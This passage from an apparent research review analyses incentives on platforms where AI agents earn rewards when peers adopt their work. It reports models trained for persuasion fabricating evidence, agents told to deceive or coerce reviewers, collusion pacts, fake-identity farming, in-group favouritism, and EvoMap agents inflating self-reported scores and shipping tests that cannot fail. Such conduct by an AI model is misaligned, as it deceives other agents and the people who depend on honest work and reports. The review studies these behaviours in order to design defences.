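After training against the neutral juror, the smaller model fabricated something in 73% of games. Against the stubborn juror, it did so in nearly all of them.

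The likely reason is that the stubborn juror left more reward to gain. Before training, the smaller model brought this juror from 10% to an average of about 59%, so a more convincing case could add up to 0.41 to the reward. If true evidence brings a neutral juror to 90%, an invented witness can add no more than 0.1. A model can also keep inventing evidence after it has used all the true evidence. The researchers trained with GRPO, which makes fabrication more likely whenever an attempt that uses it persuades the juror better than other attempts at the same case. They did not test this explanation separately.

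The stubborn juror was hard to convince but had no way to check what it heard, so it could only wait for a stronger case, whether true or invented. A sceptical adopter that can run the code or look up a source may catch a false claim and decline to adopt the contribution. If a designer makes adopters more demanding without giving them a way to check claims, contributors may respond with better-sounding evidence.

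### Lies, mistakes and remedies

Some of the fabrications may have been honest mistakes. The researchers extracted false claims from the prosecutors' messages and asked the models whether each one was true. Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, but later versions of the models were worse at recognising any given claim as false. The models also made more errors when they judged a claim as prosecutor than when they judged the same claim outside that role. Training on persuasion therefore seems to have made them less able to tell what the evidence contained.

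Better recognition would not necessarily solve the problem. When the researchers also trained the models to spot fabrications, the models became almost perfect at it but still used about as many misleading or coercive strategies per game as before.

Before training, listing permitted and forbidden strategies in the models' instructions reduced the use of forbidden ones by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one, but the effect faded as training went on. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a strategy was forbidden and then used it anyway.

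A penalty in the reward worked much better. The prosecutor lost 0.3 points for each kind of forbidden strategy that a judge model found in a conversation. This reduced the number of forbidden strategies per game by 57% and 55% for the two models. Training the models first on honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini increased the reductions to 72% and 61%. The models still became more persuasive, but by less than with the persuasion reward alone.

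Most of the improvement came from putting less pressure on the juror, and false or distorted evidence was harder to remove. The penalty may help explain this, because it counted each kind of strategy only once. A prosecutor that invented six claims lost the same 0.3 points as one that invented a single claim, and it still came out ahead if its inventions together raised the juror's belief by more than 0.3.

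The penalty also relied on a judge that could compare every message with the full evidence. The same model judged the conversations in training and in testing, so the prosecutors may partly have learned to write fabrications that the judge missed. An adoption reward would need a similar judge, but often nobody has a complete record of what a contributor knew.

Rewarding a model for persuasion does not always push it towards pressure or emotional appeals. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models to argue for one side of a controversial issue, with a reward based on how far another model's stated agreement moved. They also gave the models predictions of their opponent's likely objections and how strongly the opponent held them. One trained model shifted opinions about 39% further than GPT-4o, an older but much larger model. It relied more on common ground and answers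 to objections than its untrained version did, and less on rhetoric and appeals to authority.

These results describe the style of the arguments, not whether their claims were true. An adopter therefore can't infer from a calm, logical message that its author's reward encourages honesty.

Some of what a persuader learns may also apply only to the listener it trained with. Han and colleagues trained a second version of the same model without the predictions. It became better at persuading its training partner but worse at persuading Phi-4, a model it had not trained with. Phi-4's average shift fell from about 21 points to 16 on a 100-point scale. A similar persuader built on a different model became better at persuading Phi-4, so this does not always happen. When it does, an adoption reward could teach contributors to appeal to the quirks of the agents in their own group.

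### What happens when one ready-made agent tries to influence another

The persuasion studies trained small models. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested larger commercial and open models without training them further. They instructed one agent to persuade, deceive or coerce another, and compared the results with runs without that instruction.

In three of the tasks, a reviewer agent decided whether to approve a privacy-related proposal, a piece of code or a research report. The reviewer could consult the relevant policy, and every submission had a flaw that justified rejection. In a fourth task, two agents of equal standing negotiated a meeting time for their users.

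| Instruction to the influencing agent | Rise in approvals across the three reviews (percentage points) | Meetings at its preferred time | Negotiations with no meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to influence unfairly | – | 2.7% | – |
| Persuade | 18.9 | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 31.2 | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 5.7 | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Deception had the largest effect in both settings. Persuasion and coercion also often got the influencing agent its preferred time, but many of those negotiations ended without a deal, often because that agent rejected a compromise. The coercion runs also allowed fewer turns, which may have led more of them to end without a deal.

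The increases in approvals are partly due to persistence, because runs with an influence instruction continued after a rejection, while comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision. Some models refused to coerce, which lowered the average for coercion. In runs where the agent tried to coerce and followed the other instructions, approvals rose by about 15 points.

The persuasion runs most closely resemble a contributor seeking adoption. In the review tasks, the agent was trying to get work approved and had been told not to make things up, yet 57% of the conversations contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% in the runs without an influence instruction. The conversations with false claims accounted for 62% of the approvals gained through persuasion.

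Reviewers found false claims harder to resist than open pressure, especially when they had no document that could confirm or refute the claim. When they rejected a request after a threat, they identified the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that it had no bearing on their decision. They never gave a threat as a reason for approving a request.

In a fifth task, two research agents worked on the same safety problem and shared a forum, and one of them had a hidden instruction to steer the other in an unproductive direction. This raised by 21 percentage points the share of runs in which the other agent substantially changed direction. The increase exceeded 62 points when both agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6, while several other models had little or no effect. The agent that changed direction had its own research to do, so having a task does not by itself protect an agent from a misleading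 colleague.

### When an agent holds firm

An agent may resist more easily when it can see that the other side has something to gain. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) had a model play an accountant who estimates a figure in a company's accounts. The accountant's superior, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the chief financial officer of the company under audit then said the estimate was too high or too low, without giving new evidence. The experiment covered 12 combinations of models and reasoning settings, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5.

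The colleague and the outside reviewer each changed at least some estimates in 11 of the 12 settings simply by disagreeing. When the financial officer pushed for the company's own figure, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never gave way, while Claude Haiku 5.5 did in about a third of trials. Since the outside reviewer was as influential as the colleague, Wang concludes that the models responded to whether the challenger had a stake in the outcome, not to whether it belonged to the same firm.

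In some of the messages, the superior also hinted at a promotion for the accountant, or the financial officer hinted at a job at the company. Compared with an irrelevant remark of the same length, these hints reduced how far the models moved their estimates towards the challenger's view, by 5.8% of the gap between the company's figure and the audit team's. The hints also made the models 41 percentage points more likely to refer the matter to a superior and 59 points more likely to describe a threat to their independence.

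Both hints also praised the accountant's work, so the smaller movement may be a response to the praise rather than to the hint itself. An earlier message that only implied approval of the work had also made the models hold firm, and the hints significantly reduced movement compared with that message in only four settings. Praise is less likely to explain why the models mentioned independence, since they were reacting to a specific conflict of interest.

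The hints offered a benefit to the agent making the decision, whereas an adoption bonus goes to the agent whose work is being considered, so the comparison between challengers is more relevant. A colleague with an adoption bonus has a stake in the answer, much like the financial officer, but an adopter that does not know about the bonus may treat the colleague as disinterested. Adopters might be more careful if they were told how contributors earn their reward. Nobody appears to have tested this, and models might dismiss useful advice as well as bad advice.

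Documents changed the accountants' estimates more than opinions did. Before any challenge, some of the accountants received three documents that supported the company's figure. In every setting but one, this moved the average estimate by 10 to 70 points, where 100 is the full gap between the two figures. In the remaining setting, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance. Agents should respond to evidence this way, but it also means that a contributor that can fabricate convincing evidence could influence an adopter that a bare assertion would not move.

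### An adopter with a task of its own

The juror in the persuasion study earned nothing for a correct verdict, never found out what had happened, and did not learn from one case to the next. An agent that adopts bad code, however, may see its own task fail, and training would then make it less likely to trust similar code. Listeners in the apple games of Jaques and colleagues learned from their own results in this way, and MAPoRL's agents also saw a verifier's score beside each peer's answer.

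The platform could also take points back from a contributor each time an adopter discovers an exaggeration. Suppose an honest description of a skill persuades three out of ten peers to adopt it, while an exaggerated one persuades six. At one point per adoption, exaggeration earns three extra points. If half the adopters discover the exaggeration, the platform has to deduct more than 1 point per discovery for exaggeration to earn less than honesty. If only a tenth discover it, the deduction has to be more than 5 points.

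Such a deduction works only if adopters notice the problem, trace it to the right contribution and report it honestly. A contributor that could forge the skill's quality score would make all three less likely. Honest contributors would also face the deduction whenever an adopter wrongly blamed their work for a failure. A contributor that could leave the platform before the failures appeared would avoid the deduction.

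The experiments are therefore better evidence of which way the incentive pushes contributors than of how strongly it pushes them. How much contributors would exaggerate or mislead in a working team depends on how quickly adopters discover bad work, which none of these studies varied.

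## Can agents gain by adopting each other's work whatever its quality?

If every adoption earns the contributor a bonus, two agents can both gain by adopting everything the other produces, even when the work makes them do worse at their own tasks. Each may know that the other's work is poor and adopt it anyway because the other will adopt its work in return. Better checking by adopters would not stop this, because neither agent is deceiving the other.

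### A pact between two agents

Suppose agents A and B each publish one piece of poor work per round, then decide at the same moment whether to adopt the other's. Each adoption gives the contributor b points and takes c points from the adopter. The table shows what A earns in one round.

| | B adopts A's work | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts B's work | b − c | −c |
| A refuses | b | 0 |

*Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* uses the same payoffs to study how cooperation evolves. In a single round, A earns c more by refusing, whatever B does, so the pact can last only if the agents expect to meet again.

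Suppose they agree to adopt each other's work until one of them refuses, and never to do so again after that. Let δ be the weight that an agent puts on the next round compared with the current one, such as the chance that there will be a next round. An agent that keeps the pact expects (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total, while one that breaks it earns b once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the pact is at least as good when

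(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 1 and c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.2. If each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, an agent expects 8 points from keeping the pact and 1 point from breaking it. A milder punishment, in which both agents stop adopting for one round, raises the threshold only to c/(b − c), or 0.25.

The pact is stable, but two agents that always refuse also have no reason to change, so agents need some way to settle on adopting. Knowing which round is last also undermines the pact in theory. Both agents would refuse in that round, which removes the reason to adopt in the round before, and so on back to the start.

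### How large the bonus can be

The pact becomes harder to sustain as c, the adopter's loss from taking bad work, increases. At c = 0.9, the agents need at least a 90% chance of another round. When c reaches the bonus b, they gain nothing from the pact even if it lasts forever. A designer can therefore remove the incentive for such pacts by keeping the bonus no higher than the adopter's loss. This also holds for larger groups in which everyone adopts from everyone else, because each member gains b as often as it loses c.

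The limit leaves some room to reward useful work. In the earlier example, the helper took 2 points of effort and had three adopters, so any bonus above two-thirds of a point per adopter makes it worth writing. Each agent that adopted the shortcut lost 1 point. A bonus between two-thirds and 1 point is therefore enough to justify writing the helper, but too small for the four agents to gain by knowingly trading shortcuts. An agent could still earn more from a shortcut than from the helper if the others did not notice the flaw.

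The definition of adoption matters as much as the size of the bonus. An agent that downloads a skill and never runs it loses almost nothing, so even a tiny bonus can make it profitable for agents to agree to download each other's skills. Agents could also adopt bad code only in tasks where it does little harm. The bonus is therefore safe only up to the smallest loss an adopter can arrange, not the average loss. A designer can raise that minimum by counting only uses in tasks that affect the adopter's own reward.

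### One operator with many identities

An operator that owns both agents collects both rewards, so it needs no threat to keep them adopting each other's work. In the simplest case, an agent adopts its own work. A platform can ignore adoptions within one account, but the operator can get around this by registering more accounts.

If n identities all adopt from one another, they make n(n − 1) adoptions per round. With a bonus of b = 1 and an adopter's loss of c = 0.2 per adoption, ten identities make 90 adoptions and gain a net 72 points. Identities that exist only to adopt have no real tasks to spoil, so their c is close to zero. Limiting the bonus to the adopter's loss therefore no longer works.

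Charging for each identity is a common remedy. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009) analyses systems in which agents earn an internal currency by doing jobs for one another. Each extra identity gives an agent another chance of being chosen for a job. If identities are free, the best strategy is to create as many as possible, but the gain from each new one shrinks quickly, so a modest charge may deter most users from creating extras.

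With an adoption bonus, each new identity instead adds more than the last. The second identity adds 2 adoptions per round, while the tenth adds 18. If each identity costs 10 points, an operator with 13 identities makes a loss in the first round, but an operator with 14 makes a profit. A much smaller network would recover a one-off fee over several rounds. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) suggests an upfront deposit that covers any damage a new user might do. For an adoption bonus, the deposit would have to grow with the amount an identity could collect.

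A platform could also try to detect fake support from the pattern of adoptions. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, cites a proof that this cannot work if the score depends only on that pattern. An attacker could use fake identities to copy the best-rated agent and all the connections around it, and the copy of that agent would get the same score. Some scores that start from a set of trusted agents avoid this problem.

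Prost proposes ranking each author by its lowest score on several measures. Suppose an agent scores 40 for total adoptions and 20 for adoptions from outside its own community. A pact might raise the 40 to 95, but the agent's rank would still depend on the 20. In a simplified linear model, Prost proves that either some mix of tricks raises every measure by more than the resources it takes, or the attacker's net gain is no larger than the gap between its highest and lowest honest scores (20 points here).

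In Prost's simulations, networks of fake identities and collusion rings lost rank once they grew beyond a small scale. The ranking also reflected the quality of honest accounts less accurately. This trade-off is hard to avoid in small communities, because a platform loses expert judgment if it ignores members' opinions of one another, but makes it easy for a small ring to cheat if it counts them fully.

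### What a discount on self-citation can stop

*Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) specifies a publishing system for AI research agents that discounts self-citations. An agent's Agent H-Index is the largest number h such that the agent has h papers with at least h citations each. A citation counts as 0.1 if it comes from the same agent or from one linked to the same human researcher's ORCID, a personal identifier. Every other citation counts as 1. The index determines an agent's tier and its access to some features, so agents would have a reason to inflate it.

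Suppose an agent has five papers with two independent citations each, which gives it an index of 2. To raise the index to 5, each paper needs three more points. The table shows how many new papers this would take if each new paper cited all five old ones.

| Who writes the new papers | Weight of each citation | New papers needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself, without the discount | 1 | 3 |
| The agent itself, with the discount | 0.1 | 30 |
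| A partner with a different owner | 1 | 3 |

The discount makes self-citation ten times as much work, which may not deter an agent that can write papers automatically. It has no effect on two agents with different owners that trade citations. If each writes three papers citing the other's five, both reach an index of 5.

Dogah lists the discount and the link to an ORCID as defences against networks of fake identities. These defences work only when the identities share an ORCID. Traxia's peer review, with a human making the final decision, might keep out worthless papers, but two agents could still trade citations in otherwise sound papers. The published work is a specification, with no experiments on any of these defences.

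A stricter rule could count each owner only once per cited paper. The partner could then raise the index from 2 to 3, and reaching 5 would take three partners with different owners. The rule would make a ring harder to organise but would not prevent one.

### Citation rings among scientific journals

Journals have long competed under a similar incentive. A journal's impact factor is based on how often papers published in a given year cite its articles from the previous two years. Clarivate, which publishes impact factors, suspends journals when it judges that unusual citation patterns have distorted their scores.

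*Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2020) introduces CIDRE, a program that searches for journals that cite one another much more than expected for their size and field. It found 184 suspicious groups among 48,821 journals between 2010 and 2019. In some groups, citations from other members raised journals' impact factors by 17% to 130%. CIDRE also found 12 of the 22 groups that Clarivate had suspended for excessive citations between journals.

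Many of these groups were one-sided, with some journals giving many citations and receiving no obvious return. In several known cases, the giver and the recipient had the same publisher or shared editors, which makes them more like one operator with several identities.

Other groups had innocent explanations. In crystallography, two journals required authors who used a common program to cite the paper describing it, and that paper received 594 citations from the two journals. Without those citations, the impact factor of the journal that published it would have been 22% lower. In literature, one journal's annual bibliography supplied 119 citations to seven other journals.

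A case in surgery is harder to classify. Two journals required authors to cite a reporting guideline published in a third journal. The guideline's author was an editor of both the third journal and one of the two that required the citation. The guideline may well have been useful, but the requirement also raised the third journal's impact factor.

A ring can be hard to detect in the giver's record. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, ran CIDRE on open citation data and found none of the 15 pairs that Clarivate had named for 2018 to 2023. Missing data explained some of the failures. In two well-recorded cases, the excessive citations made up 83% and 32% of those the recipient received, but only about 6% and 4% of those the much larger giver made. CIDRE requires at least 15%, so it dropped both givers and found neither group. A popular agent could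 likewise inflate a weak agent's adoption count without its own record looking unusual.

Mohasel Arjomandi then looked only at how much each recipient depended on excessive citations. This test flagged 10 of 28 journals Clarivate had listed for the practice, about five times the rate among other journals of similar size. It also flagged one of six journals Clarivate listed later, too few to show that the test can predict new cases.

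### Do language models collude without instructions?

The evidence that language models form such coalitions on their own is weaker. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in simulated team tasks with a known best outcome for the team. Two agents in each team had a private channel as well as the public one, but they were not instructed to favour each other. The paper defines collusion as a subgroup coordinating to steer the team away from its shared objective.

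One measure of the pair's advantage was regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned by changing its own action while everyone else's stayed the same. The pair had an advantage if their regret was lower than their teammates'. This advantage was larger with the private channel than without it in 11 of the 19 models, and in 15 when the pair were told to maximise their own combined reward.

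If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to move up or down, 11 or more increases would occur about a third of the time, so the count of 11 is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion. Fifteen or more increases would occur only about 1% of the time. The private messages also mostly showed little sign of collusion. Another model rated them for this from 0 to 5, and without the instruction, the rating rose by at least one point for only two models.

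Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of an extra channel, which may simply help two agents coordinate. Some agents given a collusive instruction planned in their messages to collude but then did not act on the plan. The experiment shows what models do when they have an opportunity to collude. It gave agents no bonus for adopting each other's work, so it does not show how they respond to an adoption reward.

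### Favouritism without an agreement

Agents can also favour one another because they have seen others do so. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) placed eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions about whom to reward. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

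When agents gave up nothing by giving points, a group label was often enough to produce strong favouritism. The label led GPT-4.1-mini to give its own group 6.2 more points out of ten, and ten rounds of history added only 0.4. When the agent could keep the points for itself, the label's effect fell to 1.8 and the effect of history rose to 3.8. This second setup is closer to adoption where the adopter gives something up.

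Chen next replaced the real history with invented ones. The table shows how many more points agents gave a member of their own group than an outsider. In the history used for the last column, each group had favoured its own members, but this member had been stingy to the agent and this outsider had been generous.

| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone shared equally | Own group favoured outsiders | Stingy member, generous outsider |
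|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Most models copied whatever their group had done. All 15 OpenAI models favoured the other group after seeing their own group favour it. When an individual's record conflicted with the group's behaviour, 11 of the 15 followed the individual's record, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. GPT-6 Astra almost always shared equally in the live games but copied favouritism when its history included it. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly declined to favour its own group even with favouritism in its history.

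The effect also extended to strangers with the same group label. After reading a log in which a team's members mostly adopted from one another, a newcomer to a shared repository might favour that team's work without any pact or calculation of future rewards. Showing each contributor's own record could help, at least with stronger models. However, Chen tested gifts of points, not choices between good and bad work, and the size of the effect depended on the prompt's wording. For GPT-4.1-mini, a plain-prose version of the prompt removed the effect of history.

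### Rules for communities of research agents

Some proposals for organising research agents are meant to make such arrangements harder to sustain. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) recommends holding a persistent human or organisational operator responsible for its agents, since agents can be copied or replaced. The paper also recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. MoltJournal, an experimental journal that Törnberg runs for AI authors, applies these ideas and keeps a public log of decisions.

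Törnberg also proposes that operators earn credits by reviewing and spend them to publish. This would discourage free-riding, but Törnberg warns that it could encourage superficial reviews and collusion. A reviewer that earns credit for every review has little reason to be careful unless somebody checks the reviews too.

Choosing adopters or reviewers at random would weaken a pact between two agents by making them meet less often. Suppose each of 100 agents is equally likely to meet any other in each round, and there is a 90% chance of another round after each one. A given pair can expect about 0.09 future meetings. At 0.8 points each, those meetings are worth about 0.07 points, less than the 0.2 an agent saves by refusing to adopt bad work now. A larger ring could still survive if every member punished anyone who refused. A public log would help auditors find the ring but also help its members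 identify whom to punish.

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a running community of about ten thousand research agents that compete for computing power. Applicants and the judges who score their proposals never exchange messages, so they cannot arrange favours directly. Asaria and colleagues note that this may not be enough, because pricing agents in other research kept prices high while communicating only through prices.

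Their own system failed differently when one agent listed the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited its results. The rules covered proposals and grants but not the list of jobs. A platform that tracks adoptions only through its official repository could also miss this kind of copying.

Enforced rules seem to prevent collusion better than instructions do. Asaria and colleagues cite a simulated-market experiment in which enforced rules reduced severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a prompt telling agents not to collude did not reliably reduce it. Those agents were competing firms, so the figures may not apply to agents that share code.

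### Telling a pact from honest specialisation

Two agents may often adopt each other's work because it is good. If A writes the best database code in a team and B writes the best tests, each should rely heavily on the other. Their adoption counts could be identical to those of two agents that had agreed to adopt each other's work whatever its quality, so a designer needs to see how the pair responds when something changes.

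| Change | Honest specialists | Members of a pact |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's work gets worse | Adopt less of it | Keep adopting it |
| The partner stops adopting in return | Keep adopting good work | Stop adopting |
| The platform hides authors' names | Mostly choose the same work | Choose the partner's work less often |
| The platform ends the adoption bonus | Keep adopting good work | Stop adopting |

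The platform could create some of these changes on purpose. For example, it could offer A several working versions of a function and hide the authors' names in a random half of cases. If A chooses B's version 90% of the time with names and 85% without, the quality of the code explains most of the choice. If hiding the names cuts the figure to 30%, the name matters much more. But that drop could also occur because B's name is real evidence of reliability, or because A favours B without any agreement between them. The designer would also need to compare how A's tasks turn out when it uses B's version and when it uses the alternatives.

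Citation records offer some clues without an experiment. In the pairs of journals that Mohasel Arjomandi's test flagged, a typical citing paper cited the other journal 1.98 times, compared with 1.28 in similar unflagged pairs. The titles of the citing and cited papers also had less in common. In shared code, a comparable sign would be an agent repeatedly importing a partner's functions for tasks they do not fit, or importing them and never calling them.

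Records of ownership would also help. In a random sample of flagged pairs, 19% had the same publisher, compared with 6% of unflagged pairs. But specialists may also have the same owner, and most of the flagged pairs had different publishers. Mohasel Arjomandi treats flagged pairs as candidates for expert review, not as proof of misconduct. An adoption platform would need similar caution, because automatically penalizing frequent mutual adoption would hurt the agents that have found the most useful partners.

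## What happened on platforms where agents earn credits for reuse?

Several online platforms let AI agents publish their solutions and earn credits when other agents use them. The best documented is EvoMap, where agents had published more than 1.5 million items by the end of March 2026, but other agents had used hardly any of them. EvoMap also paid agents for publishing, so its results don't show the effect of adoption rewards alone.

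### How an agent publishes and earns on EvoMap

*Behind EvoMap* analyses 47 days of data covering 128,054 agents and their assets, which are reusable sets of instructions. Nearly all assets are either Genes or Capsules. A Gene is a general guide to a type of task, with conditions for using it, limits on what the agent may do and tests the result must pass. A Capsule is a solution to one specific problem, such as a patch for a program that keeps timing out.

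An agent that needs a solution searches its own files first and then EvoMap's central server, the Hub. If it finds nothing suitable, it writes a solution and runs the Gene's tests on its own machine. It can then publish the result in three steps:

1. The agent uploads the Gene and the Capsule, along with figures such as its confidence in the solution and the number of lines it changed.
2. The Hub rejects anything too similar to an existing asset and keeps the rest hidden.
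3. The Hub calculates a quality score. If the score reaches 25, the Hub promotes the asset, which makes it visible to other agents.

The official formula for the score, which the Hub recalculates every hour, is

score = 0.35 × intrinsic + 0.30 × usage + 0.20 × social + 0.15 × freshness.

The intrinsic part depends mostly on what the agent reports about its own work. The usage part measures how often other agents fetch the asset and successfully reuse it, the social part reflects their votes, and the freshness part declines while nobody uses the asset.

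Agents spend credits to publish and fetch assets, and they can earn credits in several ways.

| What the agent does | Credits |
|---|---|
| Registers | 200, once |
| Gets an asset promoted | 20 |
| Has an asset called by another agent | 0 to 12 per call |
| Reports the result of a test run | 10 to 30 |
| Wins a bounty for a posted task | Varies by task |

The payment per call rises with the asset's score. A score of 21 to 40 earns 2 credits, 41 to 60 earns 5, 61 to 80 earns 8, and anything higher earns 12.

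### Most assets had no users

About 98% of assets were never called, meaning that no other agent selected and downloaded them. Of the Capsules that were called, 97% were successfully reused. This suggests that agents had more trouble finding useful assets than applying them, although reuse happens on the adopter's own machine, where the Hub cannot easily check it.

The 98% figure slightly understates how popular Capsules were. About half of the assets were Genes, and Capsules received 32 times as many calls as Genes. If nearly all the called assets were Capsules, then about 4% of Capsules had at least one call. Many assets had also had little time to attract users, since agents had created 73% of them in the 30 days before data collection.

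Many assets may have been too specialised for anyone else to need. When the researchers grouped assets by topic, 59% did not fit into any group of at least 50 assets. Some users also blamed the Hub, and one complained that it was offline for 20 hours a day.

Very few assets received calls. Those in a topic group averaged 648 calls each, and the rest averaged 247. Yet promoted Capsules needed an average of only three calls to reach the 99th percentile, so a small number of assets must have had very large counts.

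Promotion was much more common than use. The Hub promoted 75% of assets, and the top 10% of agents published 82.1% of the promoted ones. Only 19% of agents had published an asset that was ever called and reused.

### Paying for publication and paying for adoption

With a 75% chance of promotion, an agent could expect to earn an average of 15 credits for publishing an asset, minus the publishing fee. The asset had only about a 2% chance of ever being called. An agent that could write assets with little effort therefore had a reason to publish many, even if it expected nobody to use them.

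The researchers blame this incentive for the large number of unused assets and conclude that agents earned most of their credits by publishing. However, their data do not include the credits paid for promotions and calls, and EvoMap's listed rates are not enough to confirm the conclusion or rule it out. At 2 credits per call, the averages of 247 and 648 calls come to between 10 and 26 credits per asset across the whole platform, including assets with no calls. Promotion comes to 15 credits per asset. Adoption may therefore have earned agents as much in total as publishing did, but nearly all of the credits from adoption went to a few assets, and a typical asset earned credits only from promotion.

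The researchers also read roughly 500 posts by EvoMap users. One user recommended running two AI systems to "farm" credits, one to claim tasks and generate solutions and the other to review and publish them. The post is evidence that some people set up agents to collect credits, but it does not show how many did, or whether any agent adopted the strategy without being told to.

The study did not compare agents under different payment rules, so low reuse on EvoMap is not evidence that adoption rewards fail. EvoMap could make that comparison by removing the promotion payment for a random group of agents and checking whether they published fewer assets, better ones, or both.

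### A quality score based on agents' own reports

About 99% of assets had no votes, and 99% had a usage score below 0.1 out of 1, so these two parts of the quality score barely varied between assets. Freshness also varied little because most assets were new. Differences in the quality score therefore came mainly from the intrinsic part.

The intrinsic part averages six measures. The agent reports five of them itself, and it scores higher for reporting high confidence, a long run of successes, a small change to the code, many specific conditions for using the solution, or a long summary. The sixth is the publisher's reputation.

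To see how easily an agent could manipulate the score, the researchers registered new agents and published Capsules, labelled as tests, that contained abstracts of academic papers. They varied the five self-reported figures and repeated each combination 30 times.

| What the agent reported | Average score | Percentile among promoted Capsules |
|---|---|---|
| Least favourable figures | 23.9 | 1.6 |
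| Figures described as typical | 38.6 | 65 |
| Most favourable figures | 40.2 | 75 |

Reporting the best possible figures instead of typical ones raised the score by 1.6 points. The typical profile may be too generous, because it includes a run of 323 successes, while an appendix to the same study gives a median of 4. With a run of 4, the score was 35.4, which would make the gain from inflated figures 4.8 points.

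The size of the reported code change affected the score most. An agent that gave the best figures for everything else but reported changing 300 lines and 8 files scored 36.0 instead of 40.2. The Hub could not verify the reported size because agents did not have to upload their full version history.

An agent also needed to exaggerate very little to get worthless work promoted. The abstracts were not solutions, yet with favourable figures they outscored about three-quarters of promoted Capsules. Even with 10% confidence and no successful runs, they came within about a point of the promotion threshold.

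There is little sign that agents fully exploited the formula. Only six promoted Capsules exactly matched the most favourable profile. The Hub also seems to discount high figures in a way the official formula doesn't show. Under that formula, the most favourable profile should have an intrinsic score of 0.91, but the Hub gave it 0.65.

EvoMap also uses the quality score to help choose the winners of its bounties. Winning assets had a median score of 38.7, compared with 35.5 for the others. The researchers suggest that the score may indicate problem-solving ability, but because a higher score makes an asset more likely to win, some gap would appear even if the score were unrelated to that ability.

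### Tests that cannot fail

EvoMap's guide for agents promises that they will receive only "battle-tested solutions". On its website, EvoMap describes its assets as "validated by real-world execution and cross-agent consensus". The Genes' own tests gave little support for either statement:

| Tests in the Gene | Share of Genes |
|---|---|
| None | 66.0% |
| Only tests that always pass | 18.2% |
| At least one apparently real test | 15.8% |

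The researchers first searched for commands that could not fail, such as printing "ok" or displaying a program's version number. They then ran the remaining tests in an empty environment without the Capsule, where a pass would show that the test does not check the Capsule. The 15.8% is an upper limit, because a test that fails in an empty environment may still be a poor one.

The researchers describe the missing tests as a way for agents to get around quality checks. Some agents may have done this deliberately, but authors seem to neglect tests even when nobody rewards them for publishing quickly. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, examined 84,200 skills on the code-sharing site GitHub, which has no such credit scheme, and found that few included steps for checking results or recovering from failures. Their sample covered only skills with more than three recorded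 changes, so it left out skills that were published and then left alone. EvoMap's fault was awarding the same 20 credits whether or not an asset came with a real test.

### What if reuse were the main payment?

If EvoMap paid only for calls, it would stop rewarding agents for publishing unwanted assets, but its data suggest that it would then mainly reward them for being first. On average, only 0.31% of the assets in a topic group had any calls, and 92.8% of the called assets were older than at least 90% of the others in their group.

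Older assets had more time to attract calls, but this alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. If assets appeared at a steady rate and each had the same small chance of a first call every day, the oldest tenth would account for about 19% of called assets, far below 92.8%. Agents may have kept choosing whatever others had already used. Early assets may also have been better, or faced less competition when demand was high. The study did not independently compare the quality of early and late assets, so it cannot separate these explanations.

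If the advantage comes from being early, paying for reuse would encourage agents to rush. Suppose a topic attracts 100 calls at 2 credits each, and the first asset gets 90 of those calls. Its author earns 180 credits, while everyone who publishes later shares 20. An agent that spends an extra week testing its work could lose most of its income to an agent that publishes an unfinished version. An agent might earn even more by publishing rough versions on many topics and seeing which ones attract users.

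EvoMap's score could increase this advantage. If an asset with a score of 38 and no usage reached the maximum usage score, its overall score would rise to 68 and its payment from 2 to 8 credits per call. A popular early asset could therefore get more calls and earn more for each one, while a better version published later would start without either advantage.

The platform could test how much early entry matters by showing some agents similar assets in random order. If later assets then received as many calls as earlier ones and worked as well, their low counts under the normal ranking would be due to their position in the search results. The platform could also reward whoever published a later version according to how much it improved on the earlier one, but this requires estimating the improvement.

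### What EpochX would pay for

EpochX, the marketplace that Wang and colleagues propose, has a formula for rewarding reuse. A skill's creator earns

R = α₁ + α₂ + … + αᵤ,

where u is the number of validated uses and each α is the payment for one use. If every use pays 2 credits, a skill with 50 validated uses earns 100 credits.

Much depends on what "validated" means. Wang and colleagues describe how EpochX would check a new skill before adding it to the marketplace, using trial runs, test cases and reviews. They also describe how the person or agent that requested a task would accept or reject the result. But they do not define what makes a single use of a skill valid. A strict definition might combine several checks:

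| Requirement | What it would exclude |
|---|---|
| The agent ran the skill during the task | Downloads that nobody used |
| The user and the creator have different owners | Owners paying themselves |
| The requester accepted the result | Uses in failed tasks |
| The result was better than it would have been without the skill | Skills that made no difference |

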